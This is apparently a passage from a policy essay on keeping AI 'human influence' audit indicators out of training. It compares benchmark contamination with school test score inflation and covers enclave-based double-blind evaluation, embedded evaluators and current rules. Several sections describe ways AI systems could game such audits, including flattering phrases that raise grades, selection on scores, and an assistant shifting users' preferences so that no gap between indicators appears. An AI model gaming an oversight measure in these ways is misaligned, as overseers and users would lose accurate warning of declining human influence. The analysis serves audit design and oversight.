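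Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could check OpenAI's claims about SWE-bench Verified because the tasks and tests were public. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If only one organisation can see the items, everyone else has to trust it to look for faults and admit them. An influence auditor could let a few outside reviewers inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, though each extra reviewer would make a leak more likely.

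A model may score lower on private items because they are harder, not because it memorised the public ones. A 2019 study in image recognition shows how to tell the difference. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had used for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old test, the newer models' advantage should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

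That result is reassuring about repeated testing, but less so about current language models, which learn from so much public text that they may have seen the test itself. It suggests that an auditor should check whether the gap between public and private scores widens with each new generation of models, which would suggest that the public test is losing validity. A constant gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the two tests.

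### Two tests in Texas

For decades, US states have run their own school tests, which everyone prepares for, and they often attach rewards or penalties to the results. The federal government has also run the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which hardly anyone prepares for. It tests a sample of students and gives no results for individual students or schools.

In the 1990s, scores on the state test in Texas rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. Teachers gave the test to their own students. The state published the questions afterwards, and each year's test looked much like the last.

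*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the Texas state test and NAEP in standard deviations, which measure how spread out students' scores are. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the group of students. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country.

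Fourth-grade math scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations in Texas between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole, so some of the improvement was probably real. Gains on the state test, measured from 1994 to 1998, were larger still. The results differed more seriously on the gap between black and white students. The gap was large on NAEP and had widened slightly, but on the state test it was only about half as large by 1998 and was shrinking quickly. An official who saw only the state results would have thought that schools were closing the gap.

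*RAND versus RAND*, a reply in Education Next, objects that students should be expected to improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum. This is reasonable, since schools are meant to teach the curriculum. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the difference doesn't prove NAEP right, and they couldn't establish its cause. They think many schools spent a lot of class time on the types of question in the state test. Other explanations fit less well. If students don't try hard on NAEP, that would be true every year and so shouldn't affect the trend. Some students did reach the top of the scale on the state test, which could have artificially narrowed the gap between groups but would also have made the state's overall gains look smaller.

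The researchers also had results from about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, who took three other tests a few weeks after the state test. The table compares some of the correlations between individual students' scores with those between school averages.

| Pair of tests | Students | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Other science test and other mathematics test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics test and other mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
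| State mathematics test and state reading test | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Students who did well on the state's mathematics test tended to do well on the other mathematics test. But schools with high averages on the state test did no better on the other test than schools with low averages (the correlation was 0.02). The state test's match with the curriculum doesn't easily explain this, since schools that teach the state's mathematics well should have at least some advantage on the other test. With only 20 schools, however, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.43 to 0.46. Klein and colleagues also warn that these schools were unrepresentative even of their own region.

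If the pattern is real, a measure can stay valid for one comparison and fail for another. Schools were under pressure to raise their scores, and the state test no longer showed which schools were ahead, though it could still show which students were. An influence indicator might similarly distinguish an assistant's better conversations from its worse ones but be useless for ranking companies. An auditor comparing companies should therefore check the indicator against other evidence for each company, not only for each conversation.

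### Kentucky and the faults of the audit test

Kentucky attached cash rewards and sanctions to its new test in the 1990s, and a dispute over inflated scores began early. A panel appointed by the state legislature examined whether the test was suitable for its intended uses. One member, Daniel Koretz, said the answer was "an unambiguous 'No'" (Education Week, 1995). The state's education commissioner strongly disputed the finding that the score gains were exaggerated.

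Teachers' accounts supported the panel. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Scores kept rising, and by late 1997 they had risen in every subject at all three school levels, according to *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997).

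Koretz and Barron then investigated how much of the rise in scores came from real learning, in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). Klein and colleagues cite this study among those that found inflated scores. A Hoover Institution publication cites an estimate that the state's test cost between $120 million and $254 million in the 1995–96 school year.

NAEP has a weakness of its own, because its average can change with who takes it, even if nobody has learned more. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but critics suspected that schools had raised the average by excluding more students with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher checked the gains using the state's test, which, unlike NAEP, carried rewards. The researcher compared the excluded students with similar ones who had taken the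 state's test and concluded that the NAEP gains were as large as first reported, which satisfied the federal education department.

An influence audit could have the same problem with exclusions. If a company replaces half its staff with AI and an auditor surveys only the remaining half, the survey would miss the people who lost the most influence, and those who remain may well report more influence than the average employee had before.

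### Correcting an inflated score

*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared two-year changes in scores on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic. Across 628 comparisons, state test scores rose faster by about 0.05 standard deviations on average over each two-year period. If that continued for ten years on an unchanged test, the difference would reach 0.25 standard deviations, about as large as the benefit of small classes in a well-known Tennessee experiment. But states often change their tests, which breaks the trend.

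The difference also varied, from 0.085 between 2013 and 2015, when few states had comparable tests, to almost exactly zero across 142 comparisons between 2011 and 2013. So pressure to raise scores doesn't always produce inflation that an outside test can detect. The researchers don't say how much of the average difference comes from inflation and how much from state tests matching what students learn.

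NAEP's results are noisy because it typically tests about 1,750 students per state in each subject and grade. Since 2015, only 38% of the variation between states in measured two-year changes has reflected real differences, and the rest has been sampling error. A withheld test can therefore be right on average but give little information about one state in one period.

The researchers found that corrected state test results gave more accurate estimates of true NAEP changes than NAEP itself did. The typical error was 0.046 standard deviations with NAEP alone, 0.087 with uncorrected state results, and 0.025 with corrected ones. Using both tests reduced the error to 0.022.

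Subtracting the average inflation isn't enough, because some states' scores are more inflated than others'. The correction instead takes the average NAEP change and adds a fraction of the amount by which a state's own gain exceeds the average state gain:

estimated NAEP change = average NAEP change + 0.22 × (state gain − average state gain)

Since 2015, the average change has been −0.008 on NAEP and 0.041 on state tests. If a state reports a gain of 0.14, the best estimate of its NAEP change is −0.008 + 0.22 × (0.14 − 0.041), or about 0.014, a tenth of the reported gain.

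Instead of discarding an influence indicator once developers have trained on it, an auditor could use a small, expensive, withheld audit to correct a large, cheap classifier every year or two. The correction works only while the relationship between the audit's results and the classifier's scores stays the same. Teachers probably prepare students for tests in much the same way from year to year, but a new model might raise the classifier's score in a new way, which would make last year's correction wrong.

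### What carries over to human influence

In these cases, scores became misleading even though the participants didn't coordinate and often didn't cheat. Developers collected public code, and teachers prepared students for the test they would take. Test designers contributed too, because they have to keep questions similar to compare results from year to year, and similar questions are easier to prepare for. An influence audit that asks the same kinds of question every year to detect a decline would have the same problem.

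Another common problem is that a test that starts out good may not stay good. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) endorses earlier work by Koretz and Hamilton showing that evidence gathered when little depends on a test can't justify using the test when a lot does. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) argues that the usual methods of validation are inadequate for this reason. Researchers did all their checks on the disempowerment classifier and HumanAgencyBench before companies had much reason to raise their scores. They would have to repeat those checks once regulators or customers started to pay attention to the results.

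Inflation is also more dangerous in an early-warning indicator than in a school test. If an inflated school test makes a small improvement look large, people may still be right that things are improving. But if people's influence fell by 0.04 standard deviations every two years and inflation added 0.05 to the indicator over the same period, the indicator would rise slightly throughout the decline.

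Human influence also has no answer key. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified could judge whether a test rejected a working program, because a program either fixes the problem or doesn't. People disagree much more about whether an assistant has respected someone's influence, as the raters did in HumanAgencyBench. An auditor who removes disputed items might remove the ones that matter to a minority of users. However, if an audit varies what test users want, the right outcome changes with each request, so memorising last year's outcomes doesn't help a model. A model could still learn to recognise the typical form of the requests, much as Texas students got used to that of the questions.

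The most important difference is that AI can change the people the indicator describes. Preparing for the Texas test didn't seem to help students much on NAEP, and the resulting gap between the two tests raised suspicion. An assistant that changes what its users want could raise both the score developers train on and the withheld score, so no gap would appear. Agreement between two influence indicators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two school tests, unless at least one of the indicators compares users with people who haven't relied on the assistant.

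## Whether many developers and deployers can keep an indicator out of training

Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of exposing an influence indicator to training, by accident or on purpose. With 20 developers, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. With 50 developers, it is about 8%. For 50 developers to have a 90% chance of keeping the indicator out, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.2%. The 5% is invented and may be too low, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that they had accidentally exposed chains of thought to their reward calculations.

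The calculation sets a very strict standard, though. If one developer trains on the indicator and the exposure does not spread, an auditor can still use the indicator on the other 19. The larger danger is that one developer's exposure spreads to others. The table shows a given developer's total chance of exposure, combining its own 5% risk with the risk from the rest of the industry.

| Chance that one developer's exposure reaches a given other developer | With 20 developers | With 50 developers |
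|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 50% | 41% | 73% |
| 100% | 64% | 92% |

Exposures can also have a common cause. If all 20 developers buy training data from one supplier, and there is a 5% chance that the data include the audit, there is a 95% chance that no developer has an exposure. But in the other 5% of cases every developer has one, and the auditor has no unaffected model for comparison.

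### Routes that no single developer controls

Publishing an indicator can expose it to every developer at once, because language models learn from public text. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming competition site but none of ten recent ones. Publishing results can also expose test items. For example, an audit report that quotes bad conversations to explain a low score makes those items public and shows developers how to do better on them.

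Training on another model's outputs is harder to notice. A small developer might use a large company's model to write examples for its own model to imitate. If the large company had trained that model on an influence indicator, the examples would contain whatever habits the indicator rewarded, such as ending advice with a question. The small developer might never have heard of the indicator. Anthropic's models can inherit habits from earlier ones in a similar way, but Anthropic has records of its own models, while nobody may have the whole history of a model trained on another company's outputs.

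Deployers add many more decisions. A company that builds a travel assistant on someone else's model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on the company's own data. It can also run A/B tests, showing two versions to different customers and keeping the one that does better. Suppose a thousand deployers each choose among eight versions by their influence scores. In the earlier example, with equal variance in influence and error, the highest-scoring of eight versions has an expected score of about 2 and an expected true influence of about 1. The average score across all thousand deployers would therefore be about one point too high, even if the model's developer had kept its promise. Averaging wouldn't remove this error, because each deployer's selection raises the score.

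Buyers and regulators can select on an indicator even if no developer or deployer does. Suppose 20 firms publish their scores and a hospital buys from the firm with the highest score. In the same example, that firm's expected score is 2.64 and its expected true influence is 1.32.

This selection can change a market over time. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding a phrase like "but you know best" sometimes improved a response's grade without changing the advice. Suppose assistants that use such phrases start with half the market and, because buyers prefer high scores, these assistants' sales grow 20% a year relative to everyone else's. After five years they have 71% of the market. The average score has risen although no firm has changed its assistant, and users have no more influence than before.

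### Who gains from exposure and who loses

A firm that raises its score by training on the indicator may win customers or get through a regulator's review more easily, but the indicator becomes less valid for everyone who relies on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this training wins a firm $3 million in sales from its rivals and does $10 million of damage to the indicator's usefulness, shared equally among 20 firms. The firm bears only $0.5 million of the damage, so it gains $2.5 million overall. If all 20 do the same, the gains in sales cancel out and each firm loses $10 million. In reality, much of the damage would fall on people outside these firms, whose loss of influence might go unnoticed, so the firms would have even less reason to avoid training on the indicator.

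Sharma and colleagues recommend using empowerment as a training signal, and a developer that follows this advice may well help its users. An agreement to withhold a particular indicator from training therefore has to restrain developers who have good reasons to use it. The agreement would be easier to keep if it named another measure of influence that they were free to train on.

The number of firms also matters. The European Union (EU) has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations. A dozen firms that expect to deal with each other for years could plausibly keep an agreement, but thousands of deployers probably couldn't without someone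 to enforce it.

### What an outsider would need to see

A promise to withhold an indicator is enforceable only if someone can detect and penalize a breach. If training on the indicator earns $3 million and an inspector would discover it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $30 million to deter a firm that cares only about money. If better detection raised the chance of discovery to one in two, any penalty over $6 million would be enough.

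An inspector can learn almost nothing from the score about how a model achieved it. The inspector would also need to know who received the audit's items and results, what information each reward and data filter used, how many versions the developer audited, and what changes staff made after each audit. If the developer trained on other models' outputs, the inspector would need to know which models produced them. Deployers would have to keep similar records of their A/B tests and fine-tuning.

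MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from Apollo Research that would supply much of this. Outside assessors would examine intermediate versions of a model and its training data, then review each point where the company's staff added data or changed the training tasks, including what staff had seen beforehand and why they acted. Apollo wants this review because each correction can be sensible on its own while the whole series has the same effect as training on the warning signs. Checking the reward code would not reveal this kind of repeated adjustment.

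An auditor could also trace leaks by giving each developer some items that no other developer receives. If later models from several developers do much better on the items given to one developer than on new items, the leak probably began with that developer. This method would not identify a developer that had trained on similar items of its own.

### Keeping items from the developer during a test

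Even a well-guarded item may leak when an auditor uses it. Auditors usually test commercial models through an application programming interface (API), the connection outside software uses. Truong and colleagues warn that every call could put items into future training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' private information particularly poorly. The developer could avoid this by giving the auditor the model itself, but would then risk losing its most valuable secret.

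Google DeepMind (2026) described an alternative called double-blind evaluation, which uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer and the evaluator first agree on the code that will run there. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions, and the answers go only to the recipients they agreed on.

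In the first trials on a commercial model, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The nonprofit OpenMined reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's internal numbers and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

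The trials were small and still required some trust in Google. MINT Lab notes that the model fit on a single graphics processor, that some of Google's code could not be inspected, and that Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. AVERI also gave Google a confidential report on the results, which Google could use to decide what to change even though the questions stayed secret.

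The method would suit an influence audit that varies what test users want, because the auditor writes their requests. It is less obvious how to use it with real conversations, since the developer already has them. An auditor could put a private disempowerment classifier in the enclave and let the developer supply encrypted conversations. The developer would not learn how the classifier worked or which conversations it flagged, and the auditor would take out only overall rates. Nobody appears to have tried this with a measure of human influence.

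The organisation that writes and guards the test items can also have conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which runs private tests of language models and also sells training data to the companies that build them. Its training data could resemble its tests, which would give its customers an advantage even if no test item leaked. AVERI accepts no money from the leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. Its director has suggested that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. This would remove one reason for an auditor to be lenient, but companies could still press to limit the auditor's access.

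### New versions and delayed publication

Truong and colleagues argue that auditors must keep replacing the items they hide. MLCommons, the industry group whose questions AVERI used, keeps a reserve of unused prompts for this purpose. Replacing items can take a lot of work. If 20 developers each get a different set of 500 new items four times a year, the auditor has to write 40,000 items a year. Giving all the developers the same 500 each quarter cuts this to 2,000, but one leak then affects all 20.

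Replacing items also makes trends harder to read, because a lower score might only mean that the new items are harder. The auditor could run some old and new items on the same models to measure the difference in difficulty. The old items would have to stay in an enclave for this to work.

An auditor could also publish items a year or two after using them. Outsiders could then check the audit for mistakes, and a model that had finished training before publication couldn't have learned the items from the published version. But in Texas, publishing old test questions helped teachers prepare students for the next test. Delayed publication therefore works best if the auditor stops using both the published questions and others of the same form.

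Delaying the scores weakens market selection on the indicator, because buyers can't choose firms by results they haven't seen, but it also delays the public's warning. An auditor could tell a regulator about a serious decline at once and publish company rankings a year later, though the regulator could still select on the scores.

### One developer tests another's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic's staff tested four OpenAI models for problems such as sycophancy and helping with misuse, and compared them with two Claude models. They found that OpenAI's two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better.

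One advantage of this arrangement for withholding is that OpenAI presumably hadn't used Anthropic's internal tests to develop its models. Anthropic had used some of the same methods while developing Claude, which could have favoured Claude in the comparison, so it is reassuring that OpenAI's reasoning models still did well.

The exercise would be much less useful as a permanent arrangement. Anthropic ran its tests through OpenAI's public API, so the questions passed through a rival's servers. It also couldn't use tests that need access to a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's models struggled with software that Anthropic had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues therefore avoided precise comparisons between the companies. Claude Opus 4 did much of the grading and was also one of the two Claude models in the comparison,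 so it may have overlooked its own faults.

They expect such exercises to remain a small part of their work because of the effort required, and think releasing tests openly would scale better. A shared influence audit would still need to withhold some items. Two companies that depend on each other's reports may also have reason to judge each other leniently, which a third party could help prevent.

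### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can see what happens between audits. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. If both companies kept these promises, evaluators could check training records directly and talk to the people who made the decisions.

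Anthropic's arrangements show how hard it is to choose evaluators. Its first partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had said in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic also gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubted that six people could audit a company of this size, because reading its internal documents could take most of their time.

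OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have limited access to staff, the projects are short, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Some of the access is still very relevant to withholding. Apollo, one of the assessors, can see training data and records of changes to training, and its tasks include assessing whether training encouraged models to work against their developers. Transluce, another, is due to learn in 2027 how evaluation results affect release decisions.

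Indicators can also enter training through evaluators. Goodfire's main task at OpenAI is to monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve safety. This work may be valuable, but it makes Goodfire's measurements part of development. If one group of evaluators helps engineers fix problems, a separate group with different measures should carry out the audit, so that the developer's staff don't learn from the auditors what the audit checks.

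Publishing evaluators' findings is another problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, though it did reserve the right to approve reports from evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

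Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The restriction matters for keeping an indicator out of training because repeated adjustment depends on what engineers read and why they made changes, and their own accounts may be the best evidence of that.

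### What current rules require

No current rule examined here clearly prohibits training on a measure used for audits. The EU's code comes closest. It calls for companies' evaluations to have "internal validity", meaning that the results are accurate and free from faults in method. Keeping test data out of training is one example of how a company might demonstrate this, as are using large samples and repeating tests. The code does clearly protect outside evaluators' tests by barring a company from storing or analysing their questions or its model's answers without their permission.

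These provisions cover only some of the ways an indicator can influence training. A company could keep test data out of training and still choose the model version with the best audit score. Under the code, companies that find an unacceptable risk are supposed to reduce it and assess the model again, which is itself a form of repeated adjustment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes an AVERI director who describes the same cycle of testing and fixing before release. Forbidding this cycle would make little sense, but a rule could require a final audit with a measure that hadn't guided any of the fixes.

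The code may not cover human influence either. The four risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning the loss of the ability to direct, change or shut down a model. Manipulation is the closest, but it requires a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. Gradually handing over decisions to a helpful assistant would count as neither manipulation nor loss of control. Companies also have to consider wider risks, including those to democracy and from concentrated power, so a company could choose to include human influence.

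Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet duties that are mandatory under the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter applies to models, not to the products that deployers build with them, so it mostly doesn't cover a deployer's A/B tests.

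American rules focus on who audits and whether an audit happens. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The terms MINT Lab reports don't restrict training on what an auditor measures. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state. The bill covers auditors' conduct, not developers' training methods.

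Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. NPR reports that they promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company could keep both promises and still train on everything the auditor measured.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download it. This makes some of the arrangements above unworkable. A deployer can fine-tune the model on its own computers and run a public influence test thousands of times without leaving a record. The original developer can't promise anything on behalf of these deployers, and usually doesn't know who they are. A custodian can't limit how often they use a test they already have.

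But an auditor can also download the model and test it privately, so the items never pass through the developer's servers. Because the published file doesn't change, an auditor can write new items after its release and be sure that this version was not trained on them. This is much harder to establish for a commercial service, which its developer can update at any time. Auditors would learn little from the result about modified copies, though, and these may be what most people use. They would therefore do better to find the most widely used products based on the model and test each separately.

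### Objections to a secret measure

A company that fails a secret audit can't easily show that the audit was wrong. Workers and users also can't check whether the audit measures the kind of influence they care about. This is a serious objection to secrecy when a score affects who gets a licence, especially since many of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions.

In reply, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring rules private, but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American university admissions test, works roughly this way. People could then criticize an influence audit without seeing its questions, for example by objecting that it ignores whether staff can reverse a decision.

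They also discuss economic models in which hiding part of a scoring system discourages gaming. Suppose an audit covers six behaviours. If the developer knows that one of them counts for half the score, it has good reason to concentrate on that one. If it knows only that the auditor will choose at random between two sets of weights, it has to spread its effort more widely. But the benefit of hiding the weights depends on assumptions, for example that the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the auditor about which behaviours it can improve with the least effort.

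Readers can't find a faulty question from the published design alone. A company that disputes its result could have an independent expert examine the questions its model failed, under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could then retire those questions. Supporters of full openness would publish everything and deal with leaks by constantly adding new questions. That would make errors easier to find but leave the auditor with no private questions for comparison.

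How much secrecy an audit needs depends on what a developer could do with the details. If the audit rewards certain phrases, publishing those phrases makes the audit almost worthless. An auditor who varies what test users want could publish nearly everything except the next set of requests, because the easiest way to score well is probably still to respond to those requests.
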